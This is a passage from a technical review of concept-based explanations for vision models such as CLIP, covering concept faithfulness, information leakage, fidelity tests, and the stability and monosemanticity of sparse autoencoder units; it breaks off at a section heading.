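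On CUB, CLIP's average score for a part was 15.58 on images of the first class with the part, 15.61 on images of the same class without it, and 12.73 on images of the other class. In half of the comparisons within the first class, the images without the part got the higher average, which is the rate expected by chance. This happened in 40% of the comparisons on ImageNet and 40% on MonumAI, a dataset of architectural styles. CLIP's score for a part evidently depends much more on the class than on whether the part is in the picture.

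Only labels for individual photographs can distinguish a model that detects attributes in the image from one that recognises the species and looks up its attributes in a table. The second model would make no mistakes against the labels of Koh and colleagues, which use a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same attributes.

Another approach is to test which part of the image a concept's score depends on. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* for twelve CBMs and their own model, EA-CBM. For each concept present in an image, they computed a heat map of the regions that raise its score and placed a 90-by-90-pixel window around the peak. They counted a hit if the window touched the region that annotators had marked for the concept. On CUB, the Label-Free CBM hit 34% of the time and VLG-CBM 22%. The best of the twelve, a CBM with human concept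 labels, reached 56%.

EA-CBM, whose training also uses the marked regions, reached 98%. More telling is what happened when they removed the region training and kept everything else:

| Dataset | Hits, with region training | Hits, without | Mean average precision, with | Mean average precision, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 98.4% | 17.8% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Pascal-Part (object parts) | 89.7% | 35.6% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
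| FunnyBirds (synthetic birds) | 99.6% | 33.2% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

On FunnyBirds, a model can predict concepts almost perfectly while its heat maps peak in the wrong place two times out of three. So good agreement with image-level labels does not show that the model relied on the right part.

The hit rate is also an imperfect measure because its window accepts near misses. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the Label-Free CBM had a hit rate of 91% but a mean average precision of only 40%, perhaps because the parts of a face lie close together. A more serious problem is that a network's features at one location can carry information from elsewhere in the image. The researchers therefore compared how much the concept score dropped when they removed the marked region and when they removed other regions. When EA-CBM's training included similar removals, the average drop for the marked region was between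 0.20 and 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. Without them it was between 0.10 and 0.84, although the hit rates were almost the same. Removing other regions lowered the score by at most 0.21 in either case. A heat map in the right place is therefore weaker evidence that a score tracks its concept than a drop in the score when the part is removed.

### The Clarity metric

Panousis and Marcos combine sparsity $S$, concept precision $P$ and class accuracy $A$ into one number, which they call Clarity. It is the harmonic mean of the three:

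$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{A}}$$

For the most accurate CLIP-based model on CUB in the first table, this gives

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.838}+\frac{1}{0.148}+\frac{1}{0.766}}=\frac{3}{1.19+6.76+1.31}\approx0.32.$$

An ordinary average would be 0.58. The harmonic mean stays close to the smallest value, so high accuracy cannot make up for false concepts. The Bernoulli model with the trained layer has a Clarity of 0.69, the highest on CUB for this CLIP model.

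The formula weights its three terms equally, but sparsity has little influence on the CUB results in that table because it is above 0.8 for every model. If the model above used 12 attributes per photograph instead of 50, with the same precision and accuracy, its Clarity would rise only from 0.324 to 0.330, though the explanation would be a quarter of the length. Sparsity also depends on how many concepts are on the list. Adding thousands of concepts that the model never uses would bring it close to 1 without changing any explanation. The formula has no term for the true attributes that an explanation leaves out.

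Including accuracy in Clarity is harder to justify if the question is whether the concept names are right. Panousis and Marcos also tested an ordinary CBM with human concept labels and varied the score above which a concept counts as present. Raising this cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased precision from 0.65 to 0.88, but it left only two or three concepts per photograph. Class accuracy fell from 62% to 15%, and Clarity fell from 0.63 to 0.26. A developer choosing a model to deploy would reasonably avoid the 0.9 cut-off, but the concepts named at that setting are more often correct, which the lower Clarity score doesn't reflect.

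The researchers defend the formula partly on the grounds that it closely matches users' trust across a wide range of weights, but people can trust an explanation whose concept names are wrong. Precision alone, compared with the precision of random picks, is a better measure of concept faithfulness.

### How concept scores go wrong

Schmalwasser and colleagues looked for the causes of unfaithful scores using Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects such as a red striped square. Each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, so the true concepts and the rule that maps them to classes are both known. They trained several post-hoc CBMs to classify images of single objects, then replaced each model's trained class layer with the true rule. If the concept scores mean what their names suggest, the true rule should classify the images accurately. Random guessing would be right one time in 36.

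| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained class layer | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True labels, abstract patterns from outside the task | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
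| True labels with 25% flipped at random, images from the task | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP, images from the task | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 (another image model), images from the task | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO (the object detector in VLG-CBM), images from the task | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Judged only with their trained class layers, all eight models look equally good. With the true rule instead, accuracy falls to 0.21 for the model that learned its concepts from abstract patterns and to 0.04 for VLG-CBM. The trained layers had learned to use scores that no longer tracked the concepts they were named after.

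Here too, concept accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the true rule works. VLG-CBM's concepts were 85% accurate, but applying the true rule to them gave results close to guessing. Grounding DINO struggled to detect the concepts in these images, and since most concepts are absent from any one object, a model can be right most of the time by rarely finding any. In the second row, concept accuracy was only 70%, but the true rule worked. The concept vectors pointed almost exactly in the right directions (their average cosine similarity with the ideal ones was 0.97), so probably only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong.

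The near-failure of VLG-CBM on Elements should not be generalised to photographs of birds, because Elements consists of geometric shapes on a white background, while Grounding DINO was trained on natural images. The true rule may also penalise scores that rank the images correctly but are on the wrong scale.

#### Learning concepts from the wrong images

The abstract patterns fail because of covariate shift: the concept means the same in both sets of images, but the images differ. A boundary that separates striped from plain patterns can cut through the embeddings of striped squares in the wrong place. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

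$$J_{\text{task}}\le J_{\text{aux}}+\tfrac12\,\hat d+\Omega+\lambda$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the average error of the concept scores on the task's images, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the error on the images used for learning the concepts. $\Omega$ accounts for limited data, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single rule for both sets, which should be small if the concept means the same in both. $\hat d$ measures how much the model's embeddings of the two sets differ. To estimate it, one trains a simple classifier to tell which set an embedding comes from. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, then $\hat d\approx2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right.

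This estimate requires no concept labels for the task, so developers can use it before they trust a concept bank. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 for CUB and the labelled images of Broden. However, the bound is a weak guarantee, because when the two sets are easy to tell apart, $\frac12\hat d$ is close to 1 and the bound permits any error rate. The argument also assumes that a concept has the same meaning in both sets, but the CUB test matched CUB's "upperparts" with Broden's "body", so some of the loss there may come from a change in meaning.

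#### Random and systematic labelling errors

Using images from the task avoids covariate shift, but those images have to be labeled. Many post-hoc CBMs use labels from a vision-language model, and some of those labels are wrong. The Elements results suggest that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, since flipping a quarter of the true labels at random did almost no harm.

The reason lies in how a linear concept layer learns. Let $\tilde c$ be the label the layer learns from, $c^*$ the true label, and $\hat c$ the layer's prediction. For the usual loss functions, training stops when the remaining errors have no relation to the embedding, $\mathbb{E}[(\hat c-\tilde c)\,z]=0$. If we measure the error against the true labels instead, we get

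$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat c-c^*)\,z]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\hat c-\tilde c)\,z]}_{=\,0}+\mathbb{E}[(\tilde c-c^*)\,z].$$

The layer is therefore also the best one for the true labels if the labelling errors $\tilde c-c^*$ are unrelated to every embedding dimension. This condition fails if, for example, the labelling model marks a boat as present in every image that contains water. Its errors are then related to the dimensions that encode water, so the layer is trained to give a high "boat" score to water, and training on more images of the same kind would not correct this.

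Random flips do not quite satisfy the condition, because a flip can only turn "present" into "absent" or the reverse, so the error depends on the true label. But they do not move the boundary between the two groups. After 25% of the labels have flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it, so a score that separates them at 0.5 is still correct.

The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO had statistically significant correlations with the embedding on both Elements and CUB. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose using the average correlation to choose between labelling models, with lower being better. On Elements, Grounding DINO has a slightly lower average (0.142) than CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), but VLG-CBM, which uses Grounding DINO, did by far the worst under the true rule. The correlation can reveal systematic errors, but it seems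 a poor way to rank labelling models.

### Leakage

A score that tracks its concept well can still carry other information. If a model always gave woodpeckers a "red head" score of 0.93 and cardinals 0.97, both scores would correctly indicate a red head, but the class layer could also distinguish the two species by the second decimal.

In terms of information theory, leakage about the class means that

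$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $\hat C_i$ is the score, $C_i$ the true concept and $Y$ the class. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. A score can leak information about other concepts in the same way. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, traces the discovery to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to show that an accurate concept score may rely on parts of the image unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the class layer exploit information about other concepts or about the class itself.

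Havasi and colleagues argued in 2022 that leakage arises when the concepts do not fully determine the class. The model can then improve its predictions by encoding the missing information in the concept scores. They proposed passing only yes-or-no concept predictions to the class layer, so scores of 0.93 and 0.97 would both become 1.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute the problem to the training objective. It trains each unit of a CBM to predict its concept but doesn't require the unit to encode only that concept. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image.

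To measure how much extra information gets through, they held back some attributes and tested how much a model's units revealed about them beyond what the true concepts reveal. They also built a CBM with an additional penalty, which pushes each unit towards a fixed value for "present" and another for "absent". The table gives the extra information as a percentage of the uncertainty about the held-back attributes, followed by class accuracy:

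| Dataset | Extra information, ordinary network | Extra information, CBM | Extra information, CBM with strongest penalty | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, CBM with strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
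| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The images in MPI3D and Shapes3D show simple objects, and the task is to predict an object's shape from concepts that do not include shape. The CBM does this almost perfectly, so nearly all the shape information it uses must pass through units named after other concepts. When the penalty stops the units from carrying this information, accuracy falls to 25% and 30%. The CBM's units even encoded information that was useless for the task, such as the object's vertical position in MPI3D.

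On CUB, the CBM held as much extra information as an ordinary network, but the amounts were small and the differences were close to the variation between runs. The ordinary CBM and the one with the strongest penalty predicted the concepts about equally well, with accuracies of 96.3% and 95.8%, so concept accuracy cannot detect leakage.

Concept scores can still fail to track the concepts they are named after when the labels come from foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as CLIP. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues examined such labels in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2026). Panousis and Marcos cite the paper for the finding that current concept bottleneck models turn labelled concepts into cues for the class that no longer match their names.

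Leakage and unfaithfulness can occur separately. In the first row of the Elements table, the concept scores are perfect, but Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the trained class layer used leaked information. A class layer that applies the true rule instead cannot use leaked information, even if the concept scores are wrong.

### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing leakage, which most researchers treat as a defect, would often make CBMs useless. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a classifier without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the class layer some other way. Without leakage, such a CBM would be inaccurate, and its explanations would still omit the missing concept.

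The proposal is to allow what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage. Each concept's representation should have two parts. The first should hold what the concept itself contributes, so that correcting it has the right effect on the prediction. The second parts, taken together across concepts, should hold whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the listed concepts. To encourage this split, training adds a penalty for misclassifying an image after all its concepts have been set to their true values.

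A test on CUB compared two models that used only 22 named concepts. One was a standard CBM with minimal leakage, and the other was a leaky model with 500 additional unnamed units that could carry any information. The leaky model classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 47.6% for the standard one. The average AUC of their concept scores was almost the same, at 0.937 and 0.939. Correcting concepts by hand improved the leaky model's predictions, but only when it was trained with an additional penalty.

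Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each class in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 for two standard CBMs trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0. The leaky model therefore seems to use the named concepts much as the standard model does.

This is a good answer to the claim that leakage must ruin the concept scores or make corrections useless, but a less convincing defence of the explanations. The leaky model's 26-percentage-point advantage must come largely from information that the 22 names do not cover. The overlap in the largest weights does not show that the unnamed units contribute little, because 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones, and in the Label-Free CBM the smaller weights often decided the prediction.

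The experiment also keeps the extra information in separate, unnamed units, so a reader can see that they exist and add up their contributions. If the information is instead encoded in the decimals of the "red head" score, the explanation doesn't show it. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model exploit accidental correlations in its training data, but considers this a general problem of neural networks and sets it aside.

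### What this measure can say about a raw embedding

In the comparison of twelve CBMs, the linear probe has no concept score or hit rate because it has no concepts to test. The missing scores don't count for or against the embedding. Concept faithfulness measures whether a method's scores track the concepts they are named after, so it doesn't apply to an embedding dimension such as dimension 212, which nobody has said stands for a beak or any other concept.

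One can still apply the measure by first naming the dimensions, for instance with CLIP-Dissect, and then testing the names on new images. A poor result could then be due to the naming method, as with the bridges that were named "prague" and "lisbon". One could also find the dimension that best matches each labelled attribute and compare its AUC with that of the concept score. On CUB, the concept scores from CLIP's text vectors would be easy to beat, since their AUC is only 0.54. The search would have to use different images from the test, because some of the 512 dimensions will match an attribute by luck.

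Single embedding dimensions may not match concepts well, even though the embedding as a whole contains much of the information about them. The linear layer that reached an AUC of 0.88 could combine all the dimensions and learned from human labels. It may also have succeeded partly by recognising the species. In an experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga, single units of an otherwise ordinary network matched concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. These units were not trained directly to predict the concepts, but training repeatedly set them to the true concept values, so they also learned from concept labels. CLIP's embedding dimensions have had no such training.

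## How much of the model's behaviour a concept explanation preserves

An explanation's fidelity is the degree to which it reproduces what the original model computes and predicts. A "red head" score can track red heads perfectly even if a classifier does not use that concept to recognise woodpeckers, so measuring fidelity requires comparing the explanation with the classifier itself.

CBMs replace the original model instead of explaining it. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) argue in *From What to How* that Rao and colleagues' linear classifier on SAE entries also can no longer explain the original CLIP. Suppose a clinic uses a linear probe to flag skin lesions, and someone builds an equally accurate CBM. If each is right on 80% of the images, they can still disagree on up to 40% of them, and in those cases the CBM explains a prediction that the probe didn't make.

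The raw embedding has perfect fidelity by construction, so a concept explanation can at best match it. A concept explanation can offer a shorter list of values, each labelled in words, and fidelity measures quantify how much of the model's behaviour that list loses.

### From reconstruction to prediction

*UFO* (2023) distinguishes three standards for how closely an explanation must match the model. The strictest requires it to match all the model's outputs on every possible image. The second requires the same match only on a fixed set of test images, and the weakest requires only the same predicted class. Researchers usually measure the weakest as agreement, the share of images for which the explanation and the model give the same prediction.

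For methods that rebuild the embedding, one can also measure the reconstruction error. If $\hat z$ is the reconstruction and $\bar z$ the average embedding, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum\|z-\hat z\|^2}{\sum\|z-\bar z\|^2},$$

where the sums run over the test images. An $R^2$ of 0.9 means that 10% of the variance is missing. How much this matters depends on where the error lies. With class weights $v_y$ and $v_{y'}$, replacing $z$ with $\hat z$ changes the lead of class $y$ over class $y'$ by

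$$(v_y-v_{y'})\cdot(\hat z-z).$$

Suppose an embedding is $z=(1,\,0.1)$, and the model's woodpecker score minus its cardinal score equals the second coordinate. The reconstruction $(1,\,-0.05)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with $z$ but changes the prediction from woodpecker to cardinal, while $(0.2,\,0.1)$ has a lower similarity of 0.93 and preserves the prediction.

### SpLiCE: poor reconstruction, good accuracy

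SpLiCE, which rewrites a CLIP embedding as a short weighted list of words, shows this gap on real images. Bhalla and colleagues replaced each embedding with its reconstruction and ran CLIP's usual zero-shot classification:

| Dataset | Words per image | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 20–35 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 20–35 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 (objects) | 20–35 | 96% | 96% |
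| VOC2007 (objects) | 20–35 | 92% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 75.0% | 76.8% |
| MIT States (objects in various states) | 512 | 46.9% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet | 512 | 55.2% | 55.2% |

With 512 words, the explanation is as long as the embedding, and Bhalla and colleagues say that it then completely recovers CLIP's accuracy. A perfect explanation would also reproduce CLIP's individual predictions, including its mistakes. On CIFAR-100, however, the reconstruction is 1.8 points more accurate than CLIP, so the two must disagree on at least 1.8% of the images.

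They also applied linear probes trained on the original embeddings to the reconstructions. On CIFAR-100, the probes were 97% accurate on the original embeddings, 97% on reconstructions with 23 or 117 words per image, and 96% on those with three or six. These figures are oddly high, since a linear probe on a larger CLIP model reached only 87.5% on CIFAR-100 in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). The two papers' figures may not measure the same thing.

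SpLiCE's reconstructions were often no better by cosine similarity than those from a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors, but they did far better in zero-shot classification. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation is that CLIP also encodes non-semantic "noise", which words cannot capture. The formula for the lead shows how this is possible, but also that what counts as noise depends on the classes. Details that do not help tell a bird from a boat may distinguish two species of sparrow. Many ImageNet classes are species that one or two words do not describe well, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably, but an explanation that only names the class explains very little.

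### EZPC: CLIP's predictions as sums over concepts

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, retested SpLiCE alongside their own method, EZPC. EZPC gives each concept $j$ a direction $a_j$ and scores both the image embedding $z$ and the class name's text embedding $u_y$ on it. The class score is the sum of the products:

$$s_y=\sum_j (a_j\cdot z)(a_j\cdot u_y)=z\cdot(AA^\top)u_y,$$

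where the columns of $A$ are the concept directions. This is the formula of Sammani and colleagues, except that EZPC learns the directions. Here too, the original predictions survive exactly if $AA^\top$ is a positive multiple of the identity matrix.

The concepts' text embeddings are far from satisfying this condition, because they all point in similar directions. Used without training, they gave almost zero accuracy. EZPC therefore starts from the text embeddings, which form a matrix $\Phi$, and adjusts them by minimising

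$$\text{mean}\,(A-\Phi)^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term keeps the directions close to their names. The second penalises differences between EZPC's and CLIP's class probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

In the table, accuracy is the harmonic mean over classes used in EZPC's training and classes held out from it.

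| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE | EZPC | EZPC's agreement with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 27.0% | 40.3% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 69.3% | 38.9% | 68.2% | 92.9% |
| CUB | 47.4% | 7.0% | 46.5% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet | 53.0% | 30.0% | 48.1% | 72.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 79.9% |

SpLiCE does much worse here than in its developers' tests. Ozdemir and colleagues ran SpLiCE with its default settings on a different CLIP model, and those settings may not have suited that model. Even so, the small losses in the developers' tests may not carry over to other versions of CLIP.

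EZPC's accuracy is much closer to CLIP's, but its predictions differ more than the accuracies suggest. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies differ by half a point, but one in five predictions is different. On ImageNet, more than a quarter of predictions are different. The KL divergence barely reflects this and is below 0.0001 on every dataset, probably because the formula uses raw similarities, which vary so little between classes that every class gets nearly the same probability. The divergence between two nearly flat distributions is small even if they peak at different classes.

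Fidelity also trades off against the concepts' meaning. On ImageNet-100, training with the KL term alone matched CLIP's accuracy of 69.3%, but nothing in that training ties a direction to its name. With $\lambda=100$, unrelated concepts appeared among the top ten for an image. At the default $\lambda=1$, the cosine similarity between a learned direction and its name's original text embedding averaged 0.65. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts keep their meaning. However, the text embeddings of two different concepts had an average similarity of 0.69, so an average of 0.65 does not show that a direction is closer to its own name than to any other.

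Agreement also depends on the number of concepts. On ImageNet-100, it rose from 69% with 250 concepts to 89% with 1,000 and 93% with 4,751. A person who reads only the ten largest contributions sees very little of the sum that produces this agreement.

### Keeping and deleting the top concepts

To find out how much the displayed concepts matter, researchers delete them and see whether the prediction changes, or keep only them and see whether it stays the same. As a control, they delete the same number of random concepts. For EZPC, deleting the ten concepts with the largest contributions changed 16.9% of predictions, compared with 1.4% for ten random ones. The deletion removes terms from EZPC's sum and leaves CLIP untouched, so it shows only what EZPC depends on and doesn't support Ozdemir and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP causally uses these concepts. Even in EZPC, 83% of predictions stayed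 the same without any of the ten concepts in the explanation.

Shi and colleagues ran both tests on their Multimodal CBM (MM-CBM). This model scores each concept once for the image and once for the class name, and sets negative scores to zero. It then multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds up the five largest products. Without any deletion, it classified 81.7% of ImageNet and 76.5% of CUB images correctly.

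| Dataset and number of concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Delete top | Delete random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet, 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |
| CUB, 1 | 40.4% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 58.8% |
| CUB, 3 | 72.6% | 57.2% | 7.6% | 27.2% |
| CUB, 5 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

Keeping the top five concepts preserves accuracy because the model uses only five. The results for three concepts are more informative, since they show that three are usually enough. The control is also demanding, because Shi and colleagues drew the random concepts from those that contributed positively to the prediction. There are typically about ten of these, so a random five will often include several of the top five.

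In any model that adds up contributions, deleting the largest terms is guaranteed to lower the sum more than deleting random ones. This would also be true of the linear probe's 512 products. The test is better suited to measuring how few units a prediction depends on. A sparse concept model may have an advantage over the raw embedding by that measure, but testing this would require running the same deletions on the probe.

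These results concern MM-CBM, not CLIP. Shi and colleagues also trained a version of MM-CBM to imitate CLIP's outputs without using class labels. Its accuracy was within a percentage point of CLIP's on ImageNet (74.7% against 75.3%) and CUB (61.7% against 62.3%). On DTD, a dataset of textures, it reached only 34.7% against CLIP's 55.3%, so the two models must disagree on at least a fifth of its images. The similar accuracies on ImageNet and CUB don't show how often the models agree on those datasets.

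Dreyer and colleagues deleted units inside CLIP itself. They trained an SAE on the vector just before CLIP's final normalisation and projection, and estimated each entry's influence on the similarity $y$ between image and class name as

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the entry's activation. On 5,000 ImageNet images, deleting entries in order of $R_j$ lowered the similarity faster than random order. It also beat an order based only on how well each entry's direction matched the class name. An entry can point towards "woodpecker" and still contribute little to a particular photograph's score.

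### Can a flexible surrogate hide poor fidelity?

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly. It may also produce an embedding unlike that of any real image, and a nonlinear model's output on such an embedding means little. The second objection is serious when many layers follow the deletion, but less so for EZPC, where deletion only removes terms from a sum.

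Their main argument concerns the alternative, which is to predict the model's outputs from the explanation. Let $E(x)$ be the explanation of image $x$, $\phi(x)$ the model's output, and $s$ a surrogate, meaning a rule that turns explanations back into outputs. The loss of fidelity is then the average of

$$d\big(\phi(x),\,s(E(x))\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference. The result depends heavily on $s$. Two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, first rebuild the embedding from the concept scores and then pass it through the rest of the original model. ConceptSHAP even trains a small neural network to do the rebuilding. A person who sees the concepts and their importances cannot do this in their head, so the surrogate can score well even if the explanation gives the person no way to reach the output. Neither surrogate uses the displayed importances at all. One could replace them with arbitrary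 numbers without changing the fidelity score.

Kumar and Ahuja propose checking that fidelity falls as random concepts replace the real ones. The earlier measures failed this check, as one would expect, since enough random directions can rebuild an embedding. Their own measure, SURF, passed. It uses a linear surrogate that includes the concepts' importances, and it counts errors on all classes, not just the predicted one. Measured with SURF, several methods that had seemed faithful were not.

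The argument is convincing when an explanation is meant to let people follow a prediction. It is weaker when the aim is only to catalogue what the embedding contains, because rebuilding the embedding is then a reasonable test. An explanation based on a simple surrogate can also still be unhelpful. If the model's last layer is linear, a surrogate with one unit per class, pointing along that class's weights, reproduces every score exactly. But explaining that a bird was classified as a woodpecker because it scored highly on the woodpecker direction only restates the prediction.

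Researchers still use the measures that Kumar and Ahuja criticise. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) passed rebuilt activations through a frozen ResNet-34 and compared four concept methods on 500 ImageNet classes. Agreement with the original predictions was between 97.6% and 100% for all four, so it hardly distinguished them. Their deletion scores, which are higher when removing the top concepts does more damage, ranged from 0.545 to 0.939, and ICE scored lowest despite 99.7% agreement. This supports the complaint about reconstruction, but Akash and colleagues respond by relying on deletion, which Kumar and Ahuja trust no more than reconstruction.

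### Sparse autoencoders: fewer units or less error

Allowing an SAE more active units can reduce its reconstruction error, but it makes the explanation longer. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the embeddings of CLIP and three similar models. With the same number of active units, the SAEs had a higher $R^2$ than other methods of finding linear directions.

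A good reconstruction can still need a long list. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs with 6,144 units on inner layers of SigLIP, a CLIP-like model, and DINOv2, an image-only model. These layers represent each image patch as a vector of 768 numbers. As a control, Li also trained SAEs whose directions stayed random while the rest of the network learned:

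| Model | Directions | Variance left unexplained | Active units per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | learned | 9.6% | 223 |
| SigLIP | random | 14.0% | 929 |
| DINOv2 | learned | 10.5% | 552 |
| DINOv2 | random | 18.5% | 1,177 |

Random directions explain 86% of the variance in SigLIP embeddings, so a high $R^2$ alone is weak evidence that an SAE has found meaningful units. The learned directions need far fewer active units, but they still use 552 to describe an embedding of 768 numbers, so the explanation is not much shorter than the embedding.

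### Do the same units come back?

If the units belong to the model, retraining the SAE from a different random start should find them again. Papadimitriou and colleagues paired the units of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity between directions. This average was 0.16 for all 4,096 units, but 0.92 for the 512 most used units, which account for 99% of total activation. The largest contributions in an explanation are therefore fairly reproducible, but the rare, specific units that a birdwatcher may need to tell similar species apart are not.

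Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects, because two units can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image. Li therefore removed a unit from the model's inner layer, separately removed its partner from another SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$. A pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}\le 0.25.$$

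A partner just passes if removing it has the same effect at half the size. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and number of units. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used SAEs with random directions. This suggests the units are not just accidents of training, but in some settings most of them have no close functional counterpart in another SAE. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and more data might make the units more stable.

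Matching directions are not enough to keep the error within the limit, because the error also depends on the units' activations. For what the two units add at the inner layer, the same error measure equals $1+r^2-2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their activation strengths. With nearly identical directions ($c=0.95$), equal strength ($r=1$) and somewhat different activations ($\rho=0.8$), the error is 0.48, almost twice the limit.

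The unstable units may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAEs in general, found that such units have little effect individually but together span subspaces that reappear in new training runs. Each SAE divides the same subspace into different units, so two equally good SAEs can give different lists of units for the same photograph. The embedding's own dimensions avoid this problem because they involve no further training, although retraining CLIP could change them too.

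## Whether concept units are easier to recognise than embedding dimensions

Concept methods cannot beat the embedding on fidelity, but they have a better chance on recognition, which depends on whether people can see what a unit's top images have in common. Researchers can test this for embedding dimension 212 as easily as for a concept unit named "woodpecker", and a few studies have tested a model's own dimensions this way.

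### The monosemanticity score

Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one kind of thing only. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues measure this by checking whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another. A separate image model, usually DINOv2, embeds a large set of images, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$. The unit's activation $a_n$ on each image is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

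$$\tilde a_n=\frac{a_n-\min a}{\max a-\min a}$$

Each pair of images gets the weight $\tilde a_n\tilde a_m$, which is large only if both images activate the unit strongly. The monosemanticity score is the weighted average similarity:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

The formula in an earlier version of the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a unit active on 50 of 50,000 images could score at most about one millionth, however similar the 50 images were. Both versions report the same scores, some as high as 1.00, so the researchers must have used the sum of the weights for both.

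The table gives scores for the 768 dimensions of a large CLIP model's final embedding and for SAEs of different widths trained on that embedding. About 20 SAE units are active per image.

| Units | Number | Best score | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimensions | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE, same width | 768 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 4 times as wide | 3,072 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
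| SAE, 16 times as wide | 12,288 | 0.85 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| SAE, 64 times as wide | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.10 |

The best embedding dimension scores only 0.01. A second type of SAE did even better than the first, with a best score of 0.82 at the same width as the embedding. The SAE units' lead looks overwhelming, but the embedding scores are oddly uniform, with an average of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0002 across all 768 dimensions. One would expect at least a few dimensions to be somewhat more coherent than the rest.

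### Why every embedding dimension scores the same

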